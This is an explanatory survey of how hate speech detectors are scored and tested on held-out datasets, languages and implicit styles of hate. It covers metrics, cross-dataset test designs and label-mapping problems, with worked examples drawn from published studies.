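# Evaluating hate speech detectors on held-out datasets and unseen styles of hate

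## Hate speech detectors, their test sets and the basic scores

A hate speech detector is a program that estimates whether a piece of text, usually a social media post, is hate speech. Most researchers use the term to mean roughly communication that disparages people for a characteristic such as race, gender, sexual orientation, nationality or religion. Basile, Bosco and colleagues (2019) used this definition in *SemEval-2019 Task 5*, a public competition on detecting hate speech. Yin and Zubiaga (2021), in their review *Towards generalisable hate speech detection*, place hate speech within two wider categories, offensive language, which covers anything rude or profane, and abusive language, which implies an intention to hurt. Swearing at a stranger over a parking space, for example, is offensive and perhaps abusive, but it is not hate speech.

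Hate speech detectors are useful to platforms because human moderators cannot keep up with the volume of posts, and keyword filters catch profanity but miss hate that avoids it. Researchers train and test detectors on datasets of posts that human annotators have labelled. A detector often does well on posts from the dataset it was trained on but much worse on posts from elsewhere. Measuring that difference requires care, first about what a detector outputs and how researchers score it.

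### From text to label

A hate speech detector uses a model to give each text a score, typically between 0 and 1, then compares that score with a threshold chosen by the developer to decide the label. A post that scores 0.62 is labelled as hate if the threshold is 0.5, but as non-hate if the threshold is 0.7.

Many current studies use a fine-tuned encoder. The standard example is BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The encoder first learns general patterns of language from large amounts of ordinary text. The developer then trains it further on several thousand labelled posts, adjusting its parameters until its scores agree with the annotators' labels. The model therefore learns what to treat as hate largely from that one collection, called the source dataset.

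The alternative is to prompt a large language model, a much bigger text generator that can take the question in plain words and needs no training on labelled posts. In *Self-Train, Then Buy*, Shubeli, Vilenchik and Golan (2026) used both kinds of model on the same posts. The prompted model was LLaMA-3-8B, an open model that Meta released in 2024. They asked it in ten different wordings whether a post was hateful, included two labelled example posts with each wording, and told it to answer with a single token, 0 or 1. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so they compared its probabilities for 0 and for 1 and averaged the result over the ten wordings to get a score between 0 and 1, as with BERT. LLaMA costs far more to run per post, so Shubeli and colleagues meant BERT for deployment and used LLaMA mainly to produce training labels.

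### The confusion matrix and the scores

A confusion matrix counts the posts with each combination of detector label and annotator label. Suppose a detector labels 1,000 posts, of which annotators marked 100 as hateful. The prevalence, or share of posts that annotators marked as hateful, is then 10%.

| | Detector: hate | Detector: non-hate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators: hate | 60 (true positives) | 40 (false negatives) | 100 |
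| Annotators: non-hate | 90 (false positives) | 810 (true negatives) | 900 |

The detector is right on 870 posts, an accuracy of 87%. A rule that never called anything hateful would reach 90%, so accuracy is of little use when hate is rare. These scores are more informative:

- **Precision** for the hate class is the share of posts with the detector's hate label that really are hateful: 60 / (60 + 90) = 0.40.
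- **Recall** for the hate class is the share of hateful posts that the detector finds: 60 / (60 + 40) = 0.60.
- **Hate-class F1** is the harmonic mean of the two: 2 × 0.40 × 0.60 / (0.40 + 0.60) = 0.48. A harmonic mean sits closer to the lower of its two inputs, so a detector cannot make up for poor precision with high recall alone.
- **Macro-F1** is the plain average of the F1 scores of the hate class and the non-hate class. For the non-hate class, precision is 810 / 850 = 0.953 and recall is 810 / 900 = 0.90, which gives an F1 of 0.926. Macro-F1 is therefore (0.480 + 0.926) / 2 = 0.703.

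A detector can have a high overall score and still do poorly on hate speech. *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues, 2017) sorted tweets into hate, offensive and neither, and reported an overall F1 of 0.90. For the hate class alone, precision was 0.44 and recall 0.61, giving an F1 of about 0.51. The 0.90 cannot be a plain average over the three classes, because the other two F1 scores would then have to average more than 1, the maximum. It must give larger classes more weight, so the hate class, with only about 5% of the tweets, has little effect on it.

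Macro-F1 gives each class the same weight regardless of its size, so Basile and colleagues used it to rank the competition entries. The score still depends on class prevalence and the decision threshold.

Two other common scores use the ranking of posts and don't require choosing a threshold. ROC AUC is the probability that a random hateful post gets a higher score than a random non-hateful one, so random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Average precision is the area under the curve of hate-class precision against recall as the threshold varies.

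### Explicit and implicit hate

Explicit hate attacks openly, through slurs or direct insults. For example, a post that calls an ethnic group stupid is hateful in the literal meaning of its words. Implicit hate leaves the reader to infer the attack from a stereotype, irony, insinuation or a coded term. No single word in the following three examples would set off a filter. Two are from *Latent Hatred* (ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues, 2021), which collected implicitly hateful tweets from the accounts of US hate groups. In one, the writer says it is no coincidence that the best places to live are mostly white. In the other, the writer pretends to be horrified that Disney might have to hire Americans. *Causality Guided Representation Learning for Cross-Style Hate Speech Detection* (Zhao, Patwa and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who is tired of doing everything alone and needs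 a woman to take care of the chores.

The line between the two styles is less firm than the examples suggest. Caselli, Basile and colleagues (2020), in *I Feel Offended, Don't Be Abusive!*, call abuse explicit when the surface of the text shows it, whether through profanity, an imperative or a plainly negative adjective, and implicit when a reader can only infer it. Ocampo, Sviridova and colleagues (2023), in *An In-depth Analysis of Implicit and Subtle Hate Speech Messages*, instead consider whether the literal meaning of the words is hateful. From ElSherief and colleagues' corpus, they relabelled only tweets that already carried the implicit label. Of the tweets they kept as hateful, their trained annotators, working from written definitions, marked 317 as explicit and 300 as implicit. A detector's score on implicit hate therefore depends a good deal on who labelled the test set.

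The distinction is still useful because detectors perform differently on explicit and implicit abuse. In 2020, Caselli and colleagues trained BERT to tell explicit abuse, implicit abuse and harmless tweets apart, and it correctly identified about 51% of the explicit cases and 10% of the implicit ones. The exact figures are not very reliable, because the training set had only 726 implicit tweets and the test set had 72. In 2026, Zhao and colleagues still described poor results on implicit hate as usual for detectors trained mostly on explicit hate.

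### The datasets that recur

Hate is rare in ordinary posts and labelling is expensive, so dataset builders search for posts likely to contain it, often using a list of words. For *HateXplain*, Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) merged three such lists and searched Twitter and Gab, a smaller social network. ElSherief and colleagues instead started with hate groups' accounts and removed every tweet that contained a listed swear word or hate term. For *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) had trained annotators write new posts designed to make a detector err, over four rounds, and retrained the detector between rounds. Researchers usually call the resulting dataset DynaHate.

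| Dataset | Primary paper | Platform | How the builders got the posts | Size | Original labels | Share of hate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Davidson and colleagues | Twitter | Search with the Hatebase word list | 24,802 | Hate, offensive, neither | 5% |
| HatEval | Basile and colleagues | Twitter | Accounts of likely victims, histories of known haters, keywords | 19,600 (13,000 in English) | Hateful or not, against women or immigrants | About 42% |
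| HateXplain | Mathew and colleagues | Twitter, Gab | Search with merged word lists | 20,148 | Hate, offensive, normal | 29% |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | ElSherief and colleagues | Mainly Twitter | Hate groups' accounts, minus explicit keywords | 22,584 | Explicit hate, implicit hate, not hate | 39.6% |
| AbuseEval | Caselli and colleagues | Twitter | New labels for OLID, an older keyword-based dataset | 14,100 | Explicit abuse, implicit abuse, not abusive | 21% (abuse) |
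| IsHate | Ocampo and colleagues | Mixed | Selection from seven older datasets | 29,116 | Explicit hate, implicit hate, non-hate; also subtle or not | 39% |
| DynaHate | Vidgen and colleagues | None | Annotators' own writing, against a detector | 41,255 | Hate, not hate | 54% |

AbuseEval has no hate label, and its positive class also includes insults to individuals that have nothing to do with race, religion or similar characteristics. IsHate draws on both HatEval and the Implicit Hate Corpus, so it is not independent of them. The table's figures for the Implicit Hate Corpus follow the overview in the primary paper. The first round of labelling for that corpus produced about 19,100 tweets, about 31% of them hateful. ElSherief and colleagues later added posts in the rarer implicit categories, some from other datasets, which probably explains part of the difference between these figures and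 the table's.

The shares of hate in the last column mostly reflect the dataset builders' choices. About 10% of the tweets that Basile and colleagues annotated were hateful, but they deliberately raised the share to 42% in the released dataset. The share in ordinary discussion is probably much lower than 10%. For *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data*, Dang, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026) crawled forum pages and comments without using hate-related keywords, then had four language models label about 240,000 of the texts. Between 1.3% and 2% were labeled hateful, depending on how they combined the models' answers. The machine labels will contain errors, but every dataset in the table has a much higher share of hate.

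### Why a random split overstates performance

Developers usually test a detector on a random split, which means they shuffle one dataset, train the detector on most of it and test on the rest. The score is a fair estimate of performance on new posts only if those posts resemble the ones in the dataset. The training and test posts were collected with the same search terms over the same period, and labelled by the same annotators under the same instructions, so a detector can score well by learning patterns specific to that dataset. In HateXplain, for example, the three content words that annotators most often highlighted as the reason for a hate label appear in 30% of all hateful posts. A detector that had learned little more than those three words could find about 30% of the hateful posts in a random test split, but almost none in a dataset whose builders had removed such words.

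Test scores can also depend on whether a detector was trained on entries by the same annotators. In the second round of DynaHate, Vidgen and colleagues got high scores when every annotator's entries appeared in both the training and test data. When they kept some annotators' entries out of the training data, performance "dropped substantially". From then on, about half the entries in their test sets came from annotators whose writing was not in the training data.

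Shubeli and colleagues' HatEval results show that a detector's score can differ widely between two test sets from the same dataset, labelled under the same guidelines. They took a BERT model trained on Davidson and adapted it to HatEval, using labels from LLaMA plus 2,000 human-labelled HatEval tweets. The adapted model reached a ROC AUC of 0.871 on test tweets split off from HatEval's training release, but the same procedure gave 0.657 on the competition's official test tweets. LLaMA, which they had not trained on HatEval, fell only from 0.799 to 0.763. Most of BERT's drop therefore seems to come from what it had learned about the training release, and less from the official tweets being harder. They cite earlier work showing that tweets with certain hashtags and terms are labelled as hate at different rates in the official training and test sets.

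Hate speech detectors have for years scored much lower on datasets other than the one they were trained on. Yin and Zubiaga's review reports drops of around 30 points of macro-F1 for the leading neural networks from before 2019, and of 2 to 30 points for BERT. Fine-tuned encoders still have this problem. Shubeli and colleagues trained BERT on one of Davidson, HatEval and HateXplain and tested it on another, covering all six ordered pairs. Without any adaptation, its mean ROC AUC was 0.672, while prompted LLaMA reached 0.874 on the same test sets. The comparison may favour LLaMA somewhat, since all three datasets are older than the model and could have been in its training data.

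A held-out dataset is one that played no part in training or tuning. It can differ from the source dataset in its posts, the share of them that are hateful, and the meaning of its hate label. Any of these differences can lower a detector's score, and the score alone does not show which ones did.

Posts in different datasets differ in platform, period, topic, style and targeted group, meaning the people a hateful post attacks. HatEval covers only hate against women and immigrants, so a detector trained on it has had no labelled examples of other kinds, such as antisemitism. In HateXplain, Jewish people are among the three groups that hateful posts attack most.

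The share of hateful posts can vary widely even when the labelling procedure is the same. Mathew and colleagues used the same labels and instructions for Twitter and Gab, and their annotators marked 8% of the tweets and 47% of the Gab posts as hateful. A difference in this share is enough to change some scores. The detector in the worked example finds 60% of hateful posts and wrongly flags 10% of the others. At those rates, its precision is 0.40 when 10% of the posts are hateful and 0.86 when 50% are.

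The meaning of the "hate" label depends on the annotators' instructions. It changes again when later researchers apply a label mapping, a rule that converts a dataset's original labels into hate and non-hate. Davidson and colleagues labeled casual slurs and quoted rap lyrics "offensive" rather than hate. When Dang and colleagues merged the two classes, the share of hate in the same collection of tweets rose from 5% to 83%.

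## How cross-dataset tests are designed

In the basic cross-dataset test, researchers train a detector on one dataset and score it on another. Because a single score does not show why a detector did badly, they run many such tests and design them so that comparing the scores rules out some explanations.

### The pairwise matrix

The most common arrangement uses every pair of datasets. Researchers convert each dataset's labels to hate and non-hate, divide the dataset into a training part and a test part, and train one detector per dataset with the same model and settings. They then score every detector on every test part. Three datasets give three detectors and nine scores, as in this invented example of macro-F1 scores:

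| Trained on | Tested on A | Tested on B | Tested on C | Row mean, without the diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **0.80** | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| B | 0.70 | **0.76** | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.58 | 0.56 | **0.90** | 0.57 |
| Column mean, without the diagonal | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.52 | |

When the results table has training datasets in rows and test datasets in columns, the diagonal holds the in-dataset scores. A row mean measures how well detectors trained on one dataset generalize to others, and a column mean measures how hard a test set is for detectors trained on other datasets. Some papers put the training datasets in the columns, so it helps to check the axes first.

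Dataset C has the lowest column mean and the highest diagonal score. A detector trained on C labels C's posts well, so the posts are not inherently hard. Either the posts or their labels must differ from those in A and B. If C's diagonal score were also low, noisy labels or difficult posts would be the more likely explanation.

Row means can mislead because each row leaves out a different test set. On C, the only outside test set that A and B share, A does better than B, 0.54 against 0.50. B still has the higher mean, 0.60 against 0.58, because its mean includes the easy test set A, while A's mean includes the harder test set B.

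The drop from the diagonal also depends on which diagonal score one starts from. Toraman, Şahinuç and Yilmaz, in *Large-Scale Hate Speech Detection with Cross-Domain Transfer*, defined a ratio for each choice in 2022. Where M(S,T) is the score of a detector trained on source S and tested on T:

- recovery = M(S,T) / M(T,T)
- decay = (M(S,T) − M(S,S)) / M(S,S)

The detector trained on C scores 0.56 on B. Its decay is −38%, because it scored 0.90 on C's own test set. Its recovery is 74%, because a detector trained on B reaches only 0.76 on B. Because C's test set is easy, decay makes C look worse than it is. Recovery is usually the better measure of what a developer loses by lacking training data from the new dataset.

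In *Detect Hate Speech in Unseen Domains using Multi-Task Learning*, Yuan and Rizoiu (2022) trained one BERT detector on each of nine datasets and tested it on all nine. The resulting 81 pairs, which include each dataset paired with itself, formed one of the larger matrices of its time. Transfer was best between two datasets that a single team had built from Reddit and Gab, with a macro-F1 of 0.84 from Gab to Reddit and 0.81 from Reddit to Gab. No detector trained on the other seven datasets scored above 0.60 on Reddit.

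They used each dataset at its full size, so their matrix also can't separate the effect of a dataset's size from the effect of its quality. The two smallest datasets, with 1,251 and 5,018 posts, have row means of 0.42 and 0.41. The other seven each have more than 10,000 posts, and their row means lie between 0.55 and 0.60. The small datasets may have lower means because their examples of hate are poor or because they have too few examples.

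### What a drop is made of

If a detector scores 0.80 on its own dataset and 0.54 on another, harder posts, a different prevalence and different labels can all contribute to the drop. A change in prevalence can lower the score even if the detector recognises hate equally well on both datasets. The detector in the earlier worked example, which finds 60% of hateful posts and wrongly flags 10% of the rest, has a macro-F1 of 0.74 at a prevalence of 50%, 0.70 at 10% and 0.56 at 2%.

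Differences in labeling can lower the score of even a perfect detector. If a detector reproduced Davidson's hate labels without error but was tested on the merged version, which also counts offensive tweets as hate, it would find only about 6% of the tweets labeled as hate, because merging raises their share from 5% to 83%.

Three controls help to separate these causes:

- Equal training size. Each source contributes the same number of posts. Toraman and colleagues found that 20% of their English training tweets were enough for 98% of the full score, but the hate class, the smallest, gained most from additional data.
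- Balanced sampling. Researchers draw hateful and non-hateful posts in the same ratio from every dataset, for testing as well as training. This removes the effect of prevalence, but the resulting precision is too optimistic for a platform where hate is rare.
- An in-dataset reference model. For each held-out dataset, researchers train the same model on an equal number of that dataset's own posts and test it on the same test part. If the reference also scores 0.54, the outside detector has lost nothing by coming from elsewhere.

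With all three controls in place, the remaining drop in performance comes from differences in the posts and in the labels. To separate these two causes, researchers must either relabel posts under one set of instructions or test within a single dataset.

### One training set, several external test sets

A developer who wants to know how one detector performs on a range of outside datasets can train it once and test it on each of them, without building a full matrix. The results depend on which datasets the developer picks, and the developer cannot tell from them whether training on another source would have worked better.

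Bourgeade, Chiril and colleagues (2023), in *What Did You Learn To Hate?*, used this design with five pretrained models and also reported in-dataset reference scores. One of their training sets was Founta, a large general collection of tweets. A model called fBERT trained on it reached a macro-F1 of 0.86 on Davidson, 0.72 on a set of racist tweets, 0.61 on a set of sexist tweets and 0.50 on the part of HatEval about women, a spread that a mean would hide.

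An in-dataset reference score is not always an upper limit. On the sexist tweets, the five models scored 0.86 to 0.87 after training on the same dataset and 0.51 to 0.61 after training on Founta. On the HatEval tweets about immigrants, however, they scored higher after training on Founta (0.57 to 0.69) than after training on HatEval's own data (0.38 to 0.42). Bourgeade and colleagues suspect a shift between HatEval's training and test tweets, which fits the gap that Shubeli and colleagues found between the same two releases. Founta also supplied about ten times as many training posts.

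### Leave-one-dataset-out

In leave-one-dataset-out testing, researchers train a detector on all the datasets but one, test it on the one they left out, and repeat until each has been left out once. This estimates how well a detector trained on every available dataset would do on a new one, but it does not show which of the training datasets helped.

Yuan and Rizoiu ran this test on their nine datasets. They trained a single BERT model with a separate output layer for each training dataset, so that each kept its own labels. They added a new output layer for a harmful-or-harmless decision, trained it on the combined data, and applied it to the held-out dataset. In a variant, they combined the separate layers' predictions by vote.

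One of the two versions beat every single-source detector on seven of the nine datasets. On posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, the combined model scored 0.68, against 0.56 for the best single-source detector. On HatEval it scored 0.64 against 0.59. Adding HatEval's own training posts raised the score to 0.75, so the other eight datasets did not make up for leaving them out. The largest failure was on a 2016 collection of racist and sexist tweets, where the combined models scored about 0.4 and the best single-source detector scored 0.60.

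Holding out one dataset can leave closely related datasets in training. When Yuan and Rizoiu held out Reddit, the training data still included Gab posts that the same team had collected and labelled. The combined model scored 0.846 on Reddit, but a model trained on Gab alone had already scored 0.838. A stricter test would hold out Gab as well.

One of the nine test sets also depended on the method under test. Yuan and Rizoiu collected tweets by American public figures and used a combined classifier, trained on the other eight datasets, to choose which to have annotated. They took every tweet it flagged as harmful and an equal number it did not flag, so the test set contains unusually many of the classifier's false alarms.

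Nasir, Sharma and Jaidka (2023) reported nearly perfect transfer in *LLMs and Finetuning*, but their study has a more serious problem. They used nine datasets and four language models, all versions of LLaMA-7B or Vicuna-7B. They trained each small classifier on a model's internal representations of 2,000 posts from one dataset. Testing each classifier on the other eight datasets gave 288 out-of-domain results. The best F1 for each test set was between 0.95 and 1.00.

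An F1 near 1 between datasets with different definitions of hate is more likely to indicate a leak than generalisation. Two of the four versions had already been fine-tuned on 1,000 posts from each of the nine datasets, including the one used for testing, so no dataset was held out for them. The other two had no such fine-tuning, but Nasir and colleagues suspect that some of the test datasets were in the models' original training data. Their input format is another possible source of a leak. It has a slot for the answer, "HATEFUL" or "NEUTRAL", and they do not specify that they left it empty during testing.

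### Splits inside one dataset

Researchers can keep the labelling instructions fixed by taking training and test posts from the same source and splitting them so that they differ in one chosen respect. This is usually the topic, the targeted group or where the posts fall in a model's internal representation.

Toraman and colleagues tested detectors on topics they had not been trained on. They collected 100,000 tweets in English and 100,000 in Turkish, each set split equally among religion, gender, race, politics and sports. A single pool of 20 annotators labelled the tweets as hate, offensive or normal. The researchers trained each detector on 18,000 tweets from one topic and tested it on 2,000 from another. On average, these detectors reached 96% of the score of a detector trained on the test topic in English, and 92% in Turkish. The average was lowest when the test topic was gender in English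 (91%) and politics in Turkish (90%). Detectors trained on sports transferred worst in both languages.

Those losses are much smaller than the usual losses between datasets, which suggests that topic alone explains little of the drop. But they were measured in weighted F1, which counts each class in proportion to its size. Only 7% of the English tweets were hateful, so a detector could miss much more hate in a new topic with little effect on the score.

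Results are very different when the split follows the targeted group and the score covers only the hate class. In *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity*, Yoder, Ng and colleagues (2022) started with four datasets that record whom each post attacks. They built a separate collection for each of ten groups, taking equal amounts of hate from each dataset and fixing the prevalence of hate at 30%. A detector trained on hate against Jewish people had a hate-class F1 of 0.80 on posts about the same group and between 0.14 and 0.35 on the other nine. Labeling every post hateful would score 0.46 at that prevalence, and 80 of the 90 cross-group scores are lower.

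Detectors transferred better between related identity groups. A detector trained on hate about race or ethnicity scored 0.74 on hate about religion, close to the 0.78 of one trained on hate about religion, but 0.42 on hate about gender or sexuality. Yoder and colleagues point out that posts often conflate ethnicity with religion, for example Arabs with Muslims, and they placed such posts in both collections.

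Training set sizes were not equalised between groups. The collection about women had 27,960 training posts and the one about men had 1,832. When tested on hate against men, the detector trained on hate against women scored 0.59, while the one trained on hate against men scored 0.47. The larger training set is the obvious explanation.

Topic and targeted group are differences that people can name. Züfle, Dankers and Titov (2023), in *Latent Feature-based Data Splits to Improve Generalisation Evaluation*, looked instead for the differences that matter to the model. Their procedure has four steps:

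1. Fine-tune a model on the dataset and extract the vector that it uses to classify each post.
2. Group posts with similar vectors into clusters.
3. Move whole clusters into a test set of 10% of the posts, keeping the share of each class the same as in training. In the harsher version, the clusters lie close together and far from the rest.
4. Train a new model on the remaining posts and test it on the removed region.

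On a Reddit dataset, hate-class F1 fell from about 0.82 with random splits to mostly between 0 and 0.25 with the harsher split. On HateXplain, macro-F1 over three classes fell by around 36 points, to random guessing or below. Prevalence did not change, so it could not explain this.

Poor training data could have caused the HateXplain models' low scores on the hard test sets, so Züfle and colleagues also tested the models on a random tenth of the data that they had set aside at the start. On that data, the models did about as well as models trained on a random split. Test sets built from one model's vectors were also hard for the other three models.

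No simple property of the text explained the difficulty in both datasets. On HateXplain, the drop was larger when the training and test posts shared fewer words, but on Reddit that relationship was weak and not statistically significant. In the examples Züfle and colleagues plotted, the test region lay between the hateful and non-hateful posts, where the model had to extend its decision boundary without any nearby training examples. They chose the region to be difficult and warn that the scores probably underestimate real-world performance, just as random splits overestimate it.

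### Transfer between languages

Cross-language tests use the same matrix, with one dataset per language and a model that can process all the languages. Their main weakness is that changing the language nearly always means changing the dataset, so the annotators, platform and period change too.

In *When Does Hate Transfer?*, Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026) ran the largest test considered here, with 14 languages and 196 scores. They fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B on each language separately, repeated every run with five random seeds, and replicated the experiments with two smaller Gemma models. For large datasets, they sampled about 9,000 training posts, half of them hateful. Five languages had too few hateful posts for that, and Persian had only 2,060 training posts. The test sets were mostly balanced too, though hateful posts made up 30% of the Urdu set and 62% of the Spanish set.

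When detectors were trained and tested on the same language, macro-F1 ranged from 0.75 for Korean and Chinese to 0.96 for English. The English detector scored 0.78 on French, 0.74 on Spanish and 0.69 on German. The weakest pairs included a Bengali detector tested on German, at 0.42, and a Chinese detector tested on Arabic, at 0.38. Random labels would score about 0.50 on a balanced test set. Bokaei and colleagues had largely equalised the prevalence of hate speech and the size of the larger training sets, so those two factors cannot explain most of the spread.

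Of three measurable properties compared with the 182 cross-language scores, similarity between the languages had the strongest rank correlation with transfer (0.46), followed by overlap in collection period (0.35) and difference in training size (−0.19). Even language similarity leaves most of the variation unexplained. The scores are not independent, because each language appears in 26 pairs, so the reported p-values are too small. The English, French, German and Spanish data all came from the same compilation project and the same years, so the strong transfer among them could reflect their shared origins as much as the relatedness of the languages.

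Foreign data can look as good as local data when there is more of it. Arabic and Indonesian detectors scored 0.80 and 0.79 on Persian, where the Persian detector scored 0.80 with less than a quarter as many training posts. With Gemma-4, the Persian detector led by 0.82 to 0.75. When Bokaei and colleagues read individual posts, they found that detectors transferred best on openly hateful ones, even between distant languages, and often failed on sarcasm and historical allusions. A detector trained on Urdu, for instance, missed Bengali sarcasm that the Bengali detector caught.

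Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection*, tried to separate the effect of changing the dataset from the effect of changing the language. They studied offensive language rather than hate. They trained a multilingual version of BERT on OLID, an English dataset, and tested it on MLMA, which has English, French and Arabic parts. Only the dataset changes between OLID and English MLMA, so they called the drop in performance between those two the dataset effect. They called any further drop on French or Arabic the language effect.

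Macro-F1 was 0.795 on OLID and 0.431 on English MLMA, a dataset effect of 0.364. It was 0.366 on French and 0.254 on Arabic, for language effects of 0.065 and 0.177. Ren and colleagues concluded that the dataset matters far more than the language, mainly because annotation standards differ.

Their calculation leaves out the share of posts that are offensive, which is about a third in OLID but 88% in the English part of MLMA. The detector found 68% of the offensive posts in OLID, and its macro-F1 implies that it wrongly flagged about 10% of the others. The table gives the scores it would have had on MLMA if both rates had stayed the same, next to the scores of a rule that labels every post offensive.

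| MLMA test set | Share offensive | Reported macro-F1 | Macro-F1 at OLID's detection rates | Macro-F1 if every post is called offensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 88% | 0.431 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| French | 80% | 0.366 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| Arabic | 73% | 0.254 | 0.72 | 0.42 |

On English, prevalence alone would have lowered the score from 0.795 to 0.61, about half of the dataset effect. The remaining loss is 0.18 for English, 0.32 for French and 0.47 for Arabic. Subtracting the English loss from the other two suggests that the change of language lowers the score by 0.14 for French and 0.29 for Arabic, compared with 0.18 for the rest of the dataset effect. These figures are rough, because macro-F1 does not divide neatly into parts and the result depends on which cause one removes first. Still, the claim that the dataset effect dominates depends on counting prevalence as part of it and assuming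 that the effect is the same size in all three languages.

### Whether pooling datasets helps

Yuan and Rizoiu's results seem to favour pooling datasets, but their combined model had far more training data than the single-dataset models. With HatEval held out, the other eight datasets contained about 118,000 posts, while the largest single dataset had 26,157. The gain could come from more varied data or simply from more data.

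Antypas and Camacho-Collados (2023), in *Robust Hate Speech Detection in Social Media*, controlled for the amount of training data. They combined English tweets from 13 datasets, removed near-duplicates, and compared three training sets: the best single dataset, a sample of the pool with the same number of tweets, and the full pool of 58,213 tweets. They reported mean macro-F1 over 12 test sets for four encoders similar in size to BERT.

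| Model | Tweets in the best single dataset | Best single dataset | Pool, same size | Full pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTweet | 5,291 | 0.583 | 0.686 | 0.701 |
| TimeLMs | 1,147 | 0.610 | 0.640 | 0.707 |
| RoBERTa | 1,147 | 0.601 | 0.628 | 0.697 |
| BERT | 2,099 | 0.572 | 0.614 | 0.679 |

Pooling datasets without increasing the total amount of data added 3 to 10 points, and using the full pool added another 1 to 7. For three of the four models, the larger amount of data helped more than its variety.

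Even the size-matched gain is not evidence of generalisation to new datasets, because the pool included training tweets from all 12 test datasets, while each single dataset included them from only one. Antypas and Camacho-Collados also balanced the classes in the size-matched sample but not in the single datasets.

They highlight a test set about prejudice against East Asians, where BERT's score rose from 0.20 when trained on the best single dataset to 0.49 when trained on the full pool. That test set is 97% hateful, and their own baseline, which labels everything hateful, also scores 0.49.

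The only truly external test set had 171 tweets, 20 of them hateful, labelled by one person. All four encoders did better on it when trained on the small balanced sample than on the full pool. RoBERTa scored 0.78 when trained on about 1,100 tweets and 0.56 when trained on 58,213. Balance may matter more than volume, but with only 20 hateful tweets in the test set, each one changes recall by 5 points.

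The 2026 language study found that pooling data indiscriminately can make detection worse. Bokaei and colleagues trained one model on about 97,000 posts in all 14 languages. Compared with single-language detectors, it scored 5 points higher on Spanish but 16 points lower on both Persian and Malay. When they used 2,000 posts from each language, 28,000 in all, the model still scored 13 points lower on Persian and 15 points lower on Malay.

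When Bokaei and colleagues pooled only languages that had transferred well to each other, the average gain was 2.9 points according to their results table, but 5.62 according to the paper's text. They again did not control for the total amount of training data. The group of English, French, Spanish and German had about 34,500 training posts, roughly four times as many as any one of those languages. They also chose the groups based on scores from the same test sets they used to measure the gain.

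They then left each language out of its group in turn, which is closer to a real held-out test. The scores were high. For example, a model trained on English, Spanish and German scored 0.95 on French, compared with 0.94 for the French detector and 0.78 for a model trained on English alone. They do not explain the jump from 0.78, and the baselines for Hindi and Bengali in this experiment differ from those in the main results. The finding needs replication before anyone relies on it.

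None of these studies both excludes the test dataset and fixes the total number of training posts. A direct test would train one detector on, say, 5,000 posts from one source and another on 5,000 posts from a mixture of sources, with the same prevalence of hate, and score both on a dataset that contributed to neither. The results could well vary by model and test set. When Bourgeade and colleagues added the Davidson dataset to Founta, which is ten times larger, RoBERTa's macro-F1 on the HatEval tweets about immigrants rose from 0.57 to 0.64, while fBERT's fell from 0.66 to 0.46.

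## Conflicting label definitions and what merging them does to results

A detector that reproduces its source dataset's labels perfectly can still score lower on a held-out dataset whose annotators meant something different by "hate". Judging how well it generalises therefore requires a rough estimate of how much of the drop comes from the difference in definitions.

### Where labels diverge

*xList-Hate* (Girón, Miralles and colleagues, 2026) compared the official definitions of hate speech used by five organisations and five social media platforms. All ten combine hostile content with a protected group, meaning one that the definition covers, but they differ in how much hostility they require. Under the United Nations' wording, pejorative language about a group is enough. Rights for Peace, a non-governmental organisation, requires incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence. A sneer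 at immigrants that calls for no action would meet the UN definition but arguably not the Rights for Peace one.

The lists of protected groups differ too. X's policy covers caste, age and disease, among other things, while the American Library Association's definition mentions race, religion, skin colour and sexual identity. Reddit's policy refers to marginalised or vulnerable groups, so it may not cover an attack on a majority.

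Yin and Zubiaga summarise the guidelines for Waseem and Hovy's 2016 collection of racist and sexist tweets, which most of the early cross-dataset studies used. A tweet counts if it contains a slur, stereotypes a minority, defends xenophobia or distorts the truth about a minority. An ambiguous tweet on a relevant topic also counts if it contains an offensive screen name. Developers often replace screen names with a placeholder before training, which would remove the only reason for such a label.

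The treatment of offensive language probably matters most, because offensive posts can far outnumber hateful ones. Offence also differs from abuse. For AbuseEval, Caselli and colleagues relabelled the tweets in OLID and marked only 21% as abusive, whereas about a third are offensive under OLID's labels. Broad labels seem to transfer better. Yin and Zubiaga cite two studies in which detectors generalised best on labels such as "toxic", "offensive" or "abusive" and less well on hate. They attribute this to disagreement over what hate is. Broad classes may also transfer better because they contain more swearing, which is easy to detect in any dataset.

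Annotators given the same instructions still apply their own standards. Some dataset builders hired crowdworkers and others used experts. Bokaei and colleagues cite evidence that annotators in different countries label posts in the same language differently, and they acknowledge that their own study only partly controlled for annotator demographics.

Dataset builders also have to merge several annotators' votes into one label, usually by majority, and this can hide a lot of disagreement. In *PersonaHate* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), three people judged each of 400 machine-written posts. Agreement between pairs of annotators averaged 0.41 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. *PersonaHate* then compares the majority vote with labels from six automated judges, a mix of language models and moderation tools. The two sets of labels matched on 98% of the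 281 posts where all three people agreed and on 87% of all 400, which implies a match on only about 60% of the 119 contested posts, not much better than a coin toss. A detector's score against majority labels therefore depends a good deal on how many contested posts the test set contains.

### Three label mappings on the same posts

Three studies from 2026 used three different rules to convert a dataset's labels into hate and non-hate.

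Dang and colleagues merged offensive posts into the hate class in Davidson, HateXplain and a Vietnamese dataset, and counted both kinds of abuse in AbuseEval as hate. They call this a simplification and warn that it may inflate recall on datasets whose original positive class was broad. In their 14-language study, Bokaei and colleagues instead kept only posts labelled as hate in the hate class and treated everything else, including offensive and abusive posts, as non-hate.

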